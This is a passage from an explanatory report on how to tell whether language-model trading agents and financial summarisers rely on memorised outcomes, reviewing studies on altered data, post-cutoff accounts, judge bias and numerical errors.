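- They replaced the price history with historical averages or with a random walk, a series in which every move is random.
- They changed technical indicators, which traders calculate from past prices, and fundamental measures such as the price-earnings ratio and return on equity.

Their main measure, prediction consistency, is the share of decisions that stayed the same:

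PC = (1/N) × Σ I[decision on original data = decision on altered data]

Here N is the number of comparisons, and I is 1 when the two decisions match and 0 when they don't. PC resembles a repeat rate, but it compares the new decision with the agent's own earlier one, which may have been bad.

| Agent | Decisions unchanged | Average shift in confidence when unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FinMem | 82.1% | 0.13 |
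| QuantAgent | 77.9% | 0.16 |
| FinAgent | 72.5% | 0.22 |
| FinCON | 71.4% | 0.25 |
| TradingAgents | 69.0% | 0.30 |

The researchers conclude that the agents are "primarily reciting memorized patterns". The last column, which restates their measure of how stable the agents' confidence was, is hard to reconcile fully with that conclusion. When TradingAgents kept its decision, its confidence still changed by an average of 0.30, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. If an agent were only reciting an outcome, its confidence should not change this much. Some of the change may be random, but the same randomness would also change some of the decisions.

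### How many decisions should change

With three options, many decisions will stay the same whatever the agent does. Suppose a careful analyst with no memory of these stocks says "buy" 50% of the time, "hold" 30% and "sell" 20%. If the analyst decided afresh after every alteration, with no regard to the earlier decision, the two would still match by chance in

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

or 38% of cases. But not every alteration should prompt a fresh decision. An analyst who buys below a price-earnings ratio of 20 and sells above 35 will hold at 24 and still hold at 29. If a share *a* of the alterations is serious enough to make the analyst decide afresh, the expected consistency is

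(1 − a) + a × 0.38

| Alterations that prompt a fresh decision | Decisions unchanged |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 38% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 29% | 82% |
| 10% | 94% |

An analyst who remembered nothing could therefore produce any of the five agents' scores if between 29% and 50% of the alterations were serious enough, but we don't know the true share. The published scores average over large changes, such as removing an earnings report on the day it came out, and small ones, such as slightly changing one of several technical indicators.

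Randomness in a model's replies also makes these scores harder to interpret. The agents in *Profit Mirage*'s later experiments ran at a temperature of 0.7, so the same prompt could produce different decisions. If an agent repeats its decision 85% of the time on identical data, a score of 82% on altered data means the alterations made almost no difference. If it always repeats its decision on identical data, the same score means the alterations changed 18% of its decisions. The main results include no repeat runs on unaltered data, so the scores could mean either.

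A tester could measure both effects by running each version twice and repeating everything with invented company names. These invented figures show two results that would look identical in *Profit Mirage*'s table:

| Decisions unchanged | If memory has no effect | If memory has a strong effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real name, same data run twice | 90% | 90% |
| Real name, altered data | 80% | 80% |
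| Invented name, same data run twice | 90% | 90% |
| Invented name, altered data | 79% | 45% |

*Profit Mirage* measured only the second row. In the right-hand column, the agent keeps its decisions because it recognises the company, but it may have only a general impression of Tesla as a good investment, without remembering what the shares did in a particular month. One way to tell is to check which decisions it keeps. An agent that remembers outcomes should keep profitable decisions more often than unprofitable ones, whereas a favourable impression of Tesla would preserve "buy" decisions whether or not they made money.

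*Profit Mirage* includes a test that is close to a baseline without memory, although the researchers don't use it as one. In their own trading system, FactFin, GPT-4o writes a program that turns prices, indicators and news into a decision. The same program then runs on the original and the altered data. It contains no information about what happened to a stock on a given date unless the model wrote that into it. The simplest version of FactFin, with only this program-writing step, left 62% of its decisions on Apple and 67% on Tesla unchanged. In the same experiment, TradingAgents left 69% of its Apple decisions unchanged. The baseline is imperfect because the model may have written a preference into the program, such as one for buying Tesla. But it suggests that fixed rules alone can produce most of the consistency that the researchers attribute to memory.

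The complete FactFin system scores between 24% and 34%, which the researchers present as the lowest leakage of any system they tested. One of its components selects trading strategies partly for low consistency, so the system was designed to produce a low score. An agent that chose at random among the three options would be useless to an investor, yet it would score about 33%, far better by this measure than any of the nine rival systems.

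### Recall, returns and extra training

The same researchers ran three other experiments to support their interpretation. The first was a recall test called FinLake-Bench (also spelled FinLeak-Bench in the paper), with 2,000 questions about the period covered by the altered-market test. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3. The average score was 85% for past prices, 90% for price trends, 90% for the best and worst performers, and 93% for the effects of events on share prices.

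These scores include partial credit. A price within 1% of the true figure earned a full point, and one within 3% earned half a point. On trend questions, the right direction alone earned half a point. Models could also make educated guesses on some of the event questions. One asked how Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter affected Tesla's shares, and a full mark required both a fall of more than 15% and a reason such as Musk's distraction. A model could work out the reason without remembering the share price.

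Still, the prices are hard to guess, so the audit is good evidence that the models had stored much of what happened to these stocks, though it does not show that they used this information. In the S&P 500 experiment described earlier, GPT-4o's memory gave it no advantage when Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked it for a "forecast".

The second experiment compared the agents' trading returns in April to September 2021, well before GPT-4o's training cutoff, with those in July to December 2024, after it. The market rose 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second. The agents' returns fell by 50% (TradingAgents) to 72% (FinMem), so an agent that earned 40% in the first period would have earned about 11% to 20% in the second. Their Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above a risk-free rate by its volatility, fell by 51% to 62%.

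All five agents did much worse, as we would expect if they had relied on remembered outcomes. But the comparison covers only one pair of half-years, and similar market returns don't make two periods equally easy to trade. People who build trading systems also tend to adjust them until they do well on past data, which makes later results disappointing even without a language model. Survivorship bias, which arises when a test includes only companies that went on to do well, may also have affected the results. *MemGuard-Alpha* describes an earlier framework, FINSABER, in which much of the excess return from language models vanished after the researchers controlled for survivorship and look-ahead bias.

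*Profit Mirage* also says that returns collapse "to a statistical zero" after the cutoff, which its own later results contradict. Between July 2024 and June 2025, TradingAgents earned more than buying and holding on all six assets tested. On Nvidia, for example, it made 59%, against 28% for buying and holding. FinMem did worse than buying and holding on Apple, Tesla, BYD and Tencent.

In the third experiment, the researchers gave two small open models extra training on market data for 30 large US companies from January 2020 to December 2022. They then tested them on the same companies in the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 55% to 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. Since the test period lies inside the training period, the models had probably seen the answers.

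On unseen data, accuracy fell by 22% and 18%. These are relative falls, so a model that began at 52% would have ended at about 41% or 43%, which is worse than random guessing if the only choices are up and down. The experiment shows how easily extra training on past prices can produce high scores that don't carry over to new data. It is weak evidence about the five trading agents, because GPT-4o learned these events from its general training text, not from repeated practice on a table of prices.

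### Predicting earnings from anonymous accounts

A forecast still has a correct answer if the tester removes only the names and leaves the figures unchanged. In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave GPT-4 anonymous company accounts in a standard layout, with no text about the company or its industry, and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the following year. The model was right about 60% of the time, compared with 53% for professional analysts.

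Kim and colleagues argue that these forecasts did not come from memory. They asked GPT-4 to guess the company and the year from the accounts, and it could not do so reliably. The model also performed well on earnings for 2023, which companies reported after its training data ended. Its accuracy dropped in crisis years, which should have been no harder than other years for a model that had memorised the outcomes.

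The accounts still contained the original figures, so the model could in principle have recognised a company from them without being able to name it. It would not have needed to do this often. If its real skill was 53%, the same as the analysts', and it remembered the outcome for a share *r* of the accounts, then

r + (1 − r) × 0.53 = 0.60

gives r ≈ 0.15. Recall on about one set of accounts in seven would explain the whole advantage.

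That much recall seems unlikely for ordinary companies. Shah and colleagues found that models know far less about the accounts of small companies than about those of famous ones. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) also warns that the risk is especially high for widely reported outcomes such as stock returns, and the direction of an obscure manufacturer's earnings gets much less coverage. Kim and colleagues found that a machine-learning model trained only for this task was about as accurate as GPT-4. If such a model can reach that accuracy from accounts alone, GPT-4 didn't need hindsight to match it, though it may still have had some.

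The paper's status is uncertain because Nikolaev withdrew a newer version from its preprint server in February 2025. We cannot tell from the withdrawal whether the results were wrong.

Bradford Levy's *Caution Ahead* (2025) is much more sceptical and attributes much of the apparent superiority of AI models in accounting and finance to artefacts of the models. Levy reports "extremely poor numerical reasoning" in commercial models, along with significant look-ahead bias, which he says "may explain a large portion of their predictability". The criticism of numerical reasoning is now out of date, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's arithmetic scores on MemoReason show. Look-ahead bias persists as models improve, because a newer model has usually learned more outcomes.

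Altering the accounts may not settle this disagreement. Accuracy could fall to 50% after small random changes to the figures either because the model had been relying on memory or because the changes had removed information it needed to analyse the accounts.

Suppose a company's revenue grew from $200m to $230m, or 15%, while its inventory grew from $40m to $52m, or 30%. Inventory growing faster than sales is often a bad sign for next year's earnings. A tester then adds random errors of up to 10% to each figure. If the first inventory figure rises by 10% and the second falls by 10%, they become $44m and $46.8m. Inventory now appears to have grown by only 6%, so the warning sign is gone. A competent analyst given the altered accounts might well predict higher earnings, and would be marked wrong when the tester compared the prediction with the actual result.

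The outcome used for scoring therefore matters as much as the way the data are altered. If the tester scores answers against the company's real earnings, a model that ignores the altered figures and recalls the outcome gets full marks, and a model that uses the altered figures loses marks. Accuracy that falls to chance could mean that the model used the altered figures, as the user asked.

Multiplying every amount by the same number would be a better test. It was useless for growth rates because it leaves them unchanged, but here that is an advantage:

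| Change to the anonymous accounts | If the model recalls outcomes | If the model analyses the accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random error in each figure | accuracy falls if the model no longer recognises the accounts | accuracy falls because useful information is gone |
| Every amount multiplied by 0.8 | accuracy falls if the model no longer recognises the accounts | accuracy stays about the same |
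| Company's name and year restored | accuracy rises | accuracy stays about the same |

The scaling factor should be fairly close to 1, because a company's size may help to predict its earnings. The model might also recognise unusual ratios, which scaling preserves, so a stable score would be stronger evidence that the model is not recalling the exact amounts than that it is not recalling anything.

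### Reversing one input at a time

In real financial news, good results, rising share prices and cheerful commentary often come together, so it is difficult to tell which of these inputs a model used. Khaybullina (2026) separated them in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* by generating earnings announcements and reversing one input at a time.

Each announcement had three inputs that could be positive or negative:

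- the share price's movement over the previous 20 days
- a sentence of opinion with no new facts, such as "I feel optimistic about this announcement"
- whether earnings per share beat or missed the analysts' forecast

Khaybullina reversed the third input by changing the forecast and leaving the company's actual earnings the same. For example, a company that lost $1.00 a share has beaten a forecast loss of $1.15 but missed a forecast loss of $0.85. The 24 sets of figures, each used with every combination of the three inputs and in two orders of presentation, gave 384 scenarios for each model.

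The models then had to say whether the share price would react positively or negatively the next day. Khaybullina used the probabilities that the model assigned to the two permitted answers, which can reveal a change too small to alter the decision. A separate test asked directly whether earnings had beaten or missed the forecast. The first three columns of figures give the change in the probability of a positive reaction, in percentage points, when each input went from negative to positive:

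| Model | Price movement | Tone | Beat or miss | Correct when asked directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.24 | 4.02 | −0.15 | 55.2% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.01 | 0.22 | −0.10 | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.55 | 30.39 | −0.19 | 63.5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6.27 | 6.46 | −0.08 | 51.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.77 | 45.01 | 6.57 | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.65 | 9.84 | 86.80 | 95.8% |

For five of the six models, changing a miss to a beat made little or no difference to the forecast. A random number generator produced these announcements, so the models could not have memorised their outcomes. If a trading agent built on one of these five models had kept its decision after the same change, *Profit Mirage*'s measure would have counted that as evidence of memorisation.

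In the four smallest models, the likely reason is that they could not reliably tell a beat from a miss. Three of them did barely better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Phi-3.5-mini, however, recognised the comparison 84% of the time but gave it far less weight than an empty expression of optimism. Khaybullina also tested irrelevant detail about an office's colour, which moved Phi's score by an average of 6.0 points in either direction, while reversing the earnings news moved it by 6.7.

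Qwen2.5-7B behaved much more like an analyst. Its response was also stronger when the gap between earnings and forecast was larger, at 94 points for a gap of 15% compared with 80 for a gap of 2%. But we can't say that its forecasts were better, because there were no real share prices to compare them with. Khaybullina notes that relying on recent price movements isn't necessarily a mistake, since they may contain information in real markets.

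All six models are small by 2026 standards, with under eight billion parameters each. Some were also very sensitive to format. When Khaybullina swapped the meanings of the answers "A" and "B", TinyLlama's forecast changed direction in 83% of cases, compared with 2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The main results average over both versions. Tests of trading agents should include a similar check, because a decision can change, or fail to change, for reasons unrelated to the market data.

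### Facts that models find but do not use

Newer and larger models can also fail to use relevant information in their judgements, especially when the prompt is long. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) wrote a paragraph about a specific risk for each of twelve US companies, such as a large legal settlement or a loan condition the company was close to breaching. They inserted the paragraph into a condensed version of the company's annual report and measured how much it changed the model's judgement.

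For comparison, they replaced the paragraph with five neutral ones of the same length. The influence of the risk is then

influence = judgement with the risk − average judgement with the five neutral paragraphs

They also inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company to see how much these changed a model's judgement. *Profit Mirage* has no equivalent control.

Next, they lengthened the prompt from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, the pieces of words that models read (very roughly 1,500 to 96,000 words). The added text was accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company, so it gave no reason to change the judgement. In separate prompts, they asked the model to state the facts about the risk, which they call retrieval and this report calls look-up.

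| Prompt length | Qwen3.5-9B: rise in probability of "sell" | Qwen3.5-9B: companies whose facts it found | Qwen3.8-max: rise in stated default risk | Qwen3.8-max: share of facts found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 tokens | 3.2 points | 12 of 12 | 6.1 points | 77% |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.5 | 12 of 12 | 3.8 | 76% |
| 32,000 tokens | 0.1 | 12 of 12 | 4.6 | 72% |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.4 | 12 of 12 | 3.2 | 74% |

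Qwen3.5-9B could still state the facts in the longest prompt, but in prompts of 32,000 tokens or more, they affected its judgement no more than an irrelevant paragraph did. A larger open model, Qwen3.5-27B, still responded by 3.4 points at the longest length, down from 10.5 at the shortest. The response of Qwen3.8-max, a current commercial model, roughly halved, but with only twelve companies the fall could be due to chance.

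A small shift in probability often leaves the decision unchanged. A model that raises its probability of "sell" from 20% to 23% has responded to the news, but its most likely decision is the same. Counting changed decisions doesn't distinguish this model from one that ignored the news. To measure the response, a tester needs the model's probabilities or a numerical judgement, such as its estimate of the risk of default.

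Liu and Liu repeated the test with real disclosures in 20 annual reports, all dated after the models' training cutoffs. They replaced each disclosure with neutral text and removed any other mention of its distinctive figures. In short excerpts, the original disclosure raised Qwen3.5-27B's probability of "sell" by 3.7 points on average, although the margin of error just included zero. For the 16 disclosures that were clearly bad news, the effect was 4.2 points and statistically significant. In the complete reports, the average effect was zero, even though the model found the facts in all 20.

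The text added in the main experiment had nothing to do with the company, so it gave the model no reason to treat one paragraph as less important. In a complete report, the other information about the company might be such a reason. The model also couldn't have relied on memory of what happened next, because the reports were too recent for it to have learned the outcomes.

This could also explain the unchanged decisions in *Profit Mirage*. Trading agents often combine news, prices, indicators and notes on past trades in one prompt, so an altered earnings report may have little influence even if the model reads it correctly. *Profit Mirage* says that long prompts contribute to "moderate leakage" in some of the agents. A long prompt can weaken the effect of each fact in it, although it doesn't add to what GPT-4o memorised in training.

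Liu and Liu also tried several ways of restoring the lost influence. Adding a short, structured statement of the relevant facts just before the question worked, raising the influence in the longest prompts to 8.5 points. Repeating the paragraph word for word near the question did little, and letting the model reason for longer did not help. Splitting the report into chunks and summarising them made things worse, because the summaries left out the risk.

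A tester could use the same method when a model's decision stays the same on altered data. If the decision changes once the altered facts appear just before the question, the model had probably given them too little weight. If it still doesn't change, and the facts ought to matter, memory becomes a more plausible explanation. Restating the facts may also give them too much weight, since 8.5 points is more than twice the effect of the original paragraph in the shortest prompt. The tester should therefore restate the facts in the same way for an invented company and compare the two responses.

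## Altered data and earlier reports in written summaries

A written summary of a company's results is harder to score than a growth rate or a trading decision because it combines figures with judgements. In a typical summary, the model looks up the revenue figure, may calculate the growth rate, and makes a judgement, such as "a strong year", that no formula determines. The prompt often also contains an earlier report, which the user included as a style example, so the model can repeat an old figure by copying it from that report as well as by recalling it from training.

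Judgements are hard to score even when the figures are right. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, condense 300 quarterly filings to about 4% of their length. Two other models then read either the full filing or the summary and decided whether the outlook was good, bad or neutral. Reading the summary changed the decision for 31.5% of filings, while rereading the full filing changed it for 7.0%. The summaries were plausible but tended to keep headline results and drop caveats. Adding dropped caveats and comparisons back restored the original decision in 37% of the changed cases, while adding other facts from the same filing restored it in 16% to 19%. It therefore makes sense to score the figures and direction words first and the judgements separately.

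### Tracing each figure

1. List every figure in the summary, with its measure, period and unit. List the direction words too, such as "rose", "fell" and "stable".
2. Look for each figure in the new data, attached to the same measure and period.
3. If it isn't there, try to calculate it from the new data, allowing for rounding.
4. If that fails, look for it in the earlier summary.
5. Then look in the true historical record, which for a real company means its published results.
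6. Test what remains against the mixed answers, and mark anything still left as unmatched.
7. Compare each direction word with the change in the new data, and note whether the earlier summary used the same word.

The follow rate and repeat rate then work as before, except that they count figures and direction words instead of whole replies.

Step 3 prevents many calculated numbers from being wrongly classified as invented. Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, found that summaries by Claude 2.0 contained an average of 2.66 numbers that did not appear in the company's report. When they checked such numbers by hand, 86% came from simple operations such as rounding, subtraction or working out a rate of change. A program that only searched for matching digits would have classified all of them as invented. It would also accept a debt of $75m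 if the report mentioned a profit of $75m.

In *AI Analyst*, Fons, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label parts of market reports as direct reference to the data, financial interpretation or external knowledge. One report, written from a year of S&P 500 prices, attributed the 2020 recovery partly to fiscal stimulus, which a list of prices can't contain. These labels help identify recall in the commentary, but a test that includes an earlier report in the prompt needs another label for text copied from that report.

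Asking a model where a figure came from is no substitute for matching. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), four open models answered a question from a document, and the researchers then removed the document or replaced it with an irrelevant fact. None of the models changed its statement about whether the answer came from the document. Those statements may have been correct, but the models evidently did not produce them by comparing the answer with the document.

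### An example in three sentences

Suppose the company's original summary reads: "Revenue rose 15% to $230m. Operating profit was $46m, or 20% of revenue. Strong demand made this another good year."

The tester changes the accounts so that revenue falls from $240m to $210m and operating profit is $37.8m. The correct change in revenue is now (210 − 240) / 240, a fall of 12.5%. The tester puts the original summary in the prompt as a style guide, and the model writes: "Revenue rose 15% to $210m. Operating profit was $37.8m, or 18% of revenue. Strong demand made this another good year."

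| Item | What it matches | Route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "rose" | the earlier summary; the new data show a fall | copying or recall |
| 15% | the earlier summary and the historical record | copying or recall |
| $210m | the new accounts | look-up |
| $37.8m | the new accounts | look-up |
| 18% | 37.8 ÷ 210 | calculation |
| "another good year" | the earlier summary, word for word | an old judgement, probably copied |

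Three of the four numbers (75%) are right. Counting the direction word as a fifth item, the follow rate is 60% and the repeat rate is 40%, and the summary's main message is the opposite of what the accounts show. A program can detect that the first sentence contradicts the accounts, because growth of 15% to $210m implies revenue of $182.6m in the previous year.

A subtler failure would be "Revenue rose 12.5% to $210m", where the model calculates the size of the change correctly but keeps the old word "rose" even though revenue fell. A checker that ignores signs would pass every number.

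In ordinary use, a summary can correctly repeat a figure from an earlier report, because new accounts include last year's figures for comparison. If revenue rises from $230m to $253m, for example, the new summary may properly mention $230m. The tester should treat that figure as taken from the new accounts unless the summary presents it as this year's revenue.

### Separating copying from recall

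The 15% in the example could have come from the earlier summary or from the model's parameters. Running the test again without the earlier summary helps to separate them, and a third run with an edited summary makes the distinction clearer:

| Prompt | If the model copies | If the model recalls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered accounts only | 15% disappears | 15% remains |
| Altered accounts and the original summary | 15% | 15% |
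| Altered accounts and a summary edited to say 17.3% | 17.3% | 15% |

Suppose the old growth rate appears in 2 of 100 summaries without the earlier report and in 14 of 100 with it. Including the report then accounts for about 12 of the 14. The model may not have copied all 12, though, because reading about the company's growth might have prompted it to recall the figure. The edited summary tests for this by giving a rate of 17.3%, which the model can't recall because nobody published it.

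The comparison is fair only if the summaries cover the same items. Without a template, a model might not mention growth, and the old rate would disappear for that reason alone. The tester can avoid this by listing the required items in every prompt, or by replacing the figures in the earlier report with blanks.

Words such as "rose" and "fell" need a further control. Companies often report growth, so a model may write "rose" because the word is common in financial summaries, without repeating any particular report. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving the model data for an invented company whose revenue falls.

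### Text written from true, swapped and invented facts

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) applied a swapped-data test to non-financial text. They put facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into short structured lists. They made a counterfactual version of each list by swapping in other real names, dates or numbers, and a fictional version with invented ones. Nine open models turned the lists into sentences in four languages.

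Kimi K3, a larger model acting as judge, scored how faithfully each text followed its list, from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the 912 lists that existed in all three versions:

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Scores fell by 0.049 points for counterfactual data, about 1% of the scale, which was less than the researchers had expected. One possible reason is that the models did not recognise the changes. When asked to sort the lists into factual, fictional and counterfactual, the best model was right 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But the two large models scored almost as well on lists they classified as counterfactual (4.92) as on those they classified as factual (4.94), so the classification seems to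 have made little difference. Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative did not help.

A small average fall in score can include serious errors. If 1.2% of the texts fell from a score of 5 to a score of 1 and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by 0.048, almost the same amount. At least one model did repeat an original answer. Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and instructed to preserve every value, but it wrote 1620, the true date.

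The task also required no arithmetic, and the models ran with reasoning switched off or set low. The result therefore applies more to the figures in a financial summary that are looked up than to the growth rates that must be calculated. MemoReason, which included arithmetic on altered documents, found clearer losses in performance.

### How the judge affects the result

When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the same texts, scores for counterfactual data fell by 0.177 points, 3.6 times as much. A researcher using only this judge could have reported a substantial conflict between the data and the models' memory.

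Kimi is the more credible judge. On 108 texts that the researchers had not used to tune the judge's instructions, it gave exactly the same score as a person 71% of the time, compared with 48% for DeepSeek. But on the texts that people had scored, Kimi scored 0.35 points higher than they did for factual data and 0.16 points higher for counterfactual data. That difference of 0.19 is almost four times the fall Kimi measured, so its bias could account for the whole effect. We can't subtract the 0.19 from the result, because the researchers chose the hand-scored texts to include more poor ones.

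Older results on market reports show a similar disagreement. Fons and colleagues had GPT-4o score short reports for consistency with the data. It gave its own reports an average of 3.77 on real share indices and 3.66 on synthetic ones, while human experts gave them 3.83 and 4.33. The experts read only a few reports, so their higher scores for the synthetic ones may be due to chance. Across all the reports, however, GPT-4o's consistency scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.33.

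A judge that has memorised a company's real results might accept the old 15% in a summary of altered accounts because it looks right, or mark the new figure as a mistake. A program should therefore do the matching wherever a figure has one correct value. If a model has to judge the wording, people should score a sample of summaries from both the original and the altered data. The tester can then check whether the judge makes more errors on one set than the other, which an overall agreement rate doesn't show. Telling the judge which data are counterfactual doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Kochelka and colleagues did so, DeepSeek became more lenient and agreed less with people.

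### Numerical errors in financial summaries

An early classification of numerical errors came from Cao and colleagues, who checked summaries of 20 annual reports by each of three models that companies have long since replaced. The percentages are shares of all the numbers checked:

| Error | Example | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated number | a net income with no source in the report | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% |
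| Arithmetic error | loans of $300m and $250m become $600m | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Rounding error | a figure rounded to the wrong value | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% |
| Context mismatch | a real number attached to the wrong thing | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |

The total error rates were 6.48%, 3.97% and 5.74%. For Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, the four types add up to less than the total, and each percentage represents only a few numbers. The classification also covers what is wrong with a figure but not where it came from. The 15% that remained in the example would probably count as a fabricated number, even though someone had published it.

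*HALoGEN* (2025), a general test of unsupported statements, examined where errors came from. Of the errors that people checked in summaries by the more capable models, 83% came from misreading the supplied text and 17% from bringing in an outside fact. The summaries were not specifically financial, but the split suggests that not every wrong figure comes from memory.

Newer systems still make errors in long documents. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four systems write 1,440 investment memos about 30 companies, using only official documents. The systems ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-flash. A program divided the memos into 77,272 claims and checked each against the same documents, recalculating any stated changes. Only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims contradicted the documents, depending on the system,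 but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one such claim.

Errors tended to cluster in the same memos. Memos by Codex, the system that used GPT-5.5, averaged 63.2 claims, of which 1.77% were wrong. If errors were independent, about 68% of its memos would contain at least one (1 − (1 − 0.0177)^63.2). In fact, 37% did, and those averaged three errors each.

Of the 1,063 contradicted claims, 155 were wrong growth calculations, or about one for every nine memos. Codex also wrongly stated 132 times that a company had not disclosed something. The study doesn't identify where the wrong figures came from, but an investment practitioner who read some of the memos found statements about events after the reporting period. Since the systems were supposed to use only documents for that period, these statements probably came from training data. The program often labelled them "unverified" because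 nothing in the documents contradicted them, so counting contradictions can miss statements recalled from training data.

Human reviewers confirmed 188 of the 200 contradictions they checked. The paper leaves blank the results of a similar check on claims the program approved, so we don't know how many errors the program missed.

### Stock figures from extra training

Extra training can also teach a model figures unrelated to the company in the prompt. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on about 1,000 examples of financial writing. They trained a second version on the same examples plus another 2,500 examples of financial questions and calculations. Both versions then inserted recurring figures into summaries of unrelated material. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the first version's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" appeared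 in 50% of the second's.

One passage included 142% growth in data-centre revenue but no amounts of money. The original model kept the 142%. The first trained version wrote that the company had grown 13%, and the second wrote that the company had grown 11% and its data centres 14%. Both trained versions added revenue and cash flow figures that were not in the passage. Li and Liu call this "template injection".

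The clearest evidence comes from the 120 passages that contain no absolute amounts, because any amount of money in their summaries must be unsupported. The original model included such an amount in only one summary, while the two trained versions did so in 97% and 90% of theirs. Over all 240 passages, the trained versions' rates were 82.5% and 90.8%. The paper's abstract gives 98% for the second version, but its detailed counts support 90.8%.

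The rates for passages that do contain amounts are less reliable, because the detector raised false alarms. It flagged 35% of the original model's summaries of real filings that contained amounts, although Li and Liu found that the model had reproduced the amounts faithfully. It also flagged 41% of that model's summaries of synthetic passages without amounts, mainly for phrases such as "remained stable" that were in the source. A direction word is an error only if the data don't support it, so a program has to check the word against the source before counting it as an error.

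In a swapped-data test, a tester who searched only for a company's old figures would miss template injection, because $1,011m is neither the old figure nor the new one. The tester can catch it by checking whether the same figures, matching neither the old data nor the new, appear in summaries of different companies. The experiment used one small, old model, so its rates don't apply to current commercial systems.

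### Copying from example reports

No published study appears to have measured how often models copy figures from an example report or the previous period's report into a new financial summary. The available evidence comes from systems that reuse old reports and from experiments on other kinds of writing.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ANALYSISBANK*, built a library of analytical patterns from 1,100 expert reports. Each entry describes a situation, such as revenue falling less than a competitor's, and gives an instruction for analysing it. The researchers removed names, figures and dates from the description and the instruction, but each entry also keeps the expert's original passage, figures included. According to the main text, the model is given this passage when it writes, but according to the appendix, the default setting leaves it out, so it is unclear whether the model had old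 figures to copy in the main tests.

One variation, which used the original passages without the abstract instructions, got 98.2% of its checked numbers right, compared with 97.2% for the full system. This suggests that the model did not often copy figures from the passages. But the score excludes numbers that the judge could not check, and a figure copied from another company's report could easily be one of them.

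An example that the researchers present as a success shows why tracing would help. The system wrote that a company's operating cash flow of $347m was only 31.5% of a larger competitor's $1.1bn. The percentage is correct for those two figures. But a company wouldn't normally give a competitor's cash flow in its earnings call, and the researchers don't say where the $1.1bn came from.

People also checked claims from these reports against the source. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the source contradicted 4.7% of the system's claims, compared with 6.6% for simpler methods. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the rates were 15.3% and 5.5%, respectively. These rates include every kind of error, so they don't show how much copying took place.

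*ReSpark* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reuses the analysis in an old report instead of its results. The system divides the report into sections, identifies the question each one answers, and writes code to answer that question from the new data. The model then writes the text from the new results. It doesn't need the old figures, but some could still appear in the new report.

Outside finance, copying can be very common without safeguards. *IdeaAnchor* (2026), a study of generating research ideas from papers, found complete leakage of reference material when the prompt had no protection. Five of six prompting strategies reduced true leakage to between 0% and 2%. The measure counted any reference to the material, so it doesn't estimate how often models copy numbers, but the results suggest that clear instructions on using an example may help a lot.

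Removing outdated information from a conversation seems harder. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models' later answers still contained ideas that the conversation had already ruled out, and none of the tested methods eliminated this problem. It was worse when a summary replaced the full conversation, possibly because the summary no longer showed which ideas had been rejected. In financial work, a summary of a long conversation might keep "up 15%" but omit that the company had restated its accounts.

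Doing the calculation outside the model is a more direct way to prevent the error in the three-sentence example. *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system from autumn 2023 in which ordinary code calculates the percentage changes and chooses "increase" or "decrease". The model receives a finished sentence, so it only has to look up the growth rate. If the user also leaves last year's report in the prompt, the model can still copy the old sentence, so the figures still need tracing.

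## Tests on data published after training

A tester can use accounts published after the model's training ended, instead of altering a company's accounts. The model can't have memorised the correct answer, and the tester doesn't have to keep an altered balance sheet consistent.

Suppose the company in the running example then reports revenue of $253m, up from $230m, which is growth of 23 / 230, or 10%. A model whose training ended before the announcement may still have memorised figures from earlier years. An answer of 15% would repeat the previous year's growth rate, and an answer of 26.5% would compare the new revenue with the $200m from two years before. New accounts therefore serve the same purpose as a swap, provided that the growth rate has changed. The tester should also check what the company told investors before the cutoff, since the model may have memorised a forecast of "about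 10%".

| | Altered accounts | Accounts from after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realism | The tester has to keep the figures consistent and plausible | The figures are genuine |
| Sample size | As many versions as the tester wants | Only what companies have published since the cutoff |
| Training cutoff | Makes little difference | If the tester has the wrong date, the model may have memorised the answers |
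| Other changes | Company, period and wording stay the same | Business conditions and wording may change too |
| Web search | Can find the original answer | Can find the correct answer |

Testers should switch off web search when testing a model on new accounts, because a model that finds the published growth rate online will appear to have calculated it. Search is less of a problem in a test on altered accounts, where the published rate is the wrong answer and the tester will notice it.

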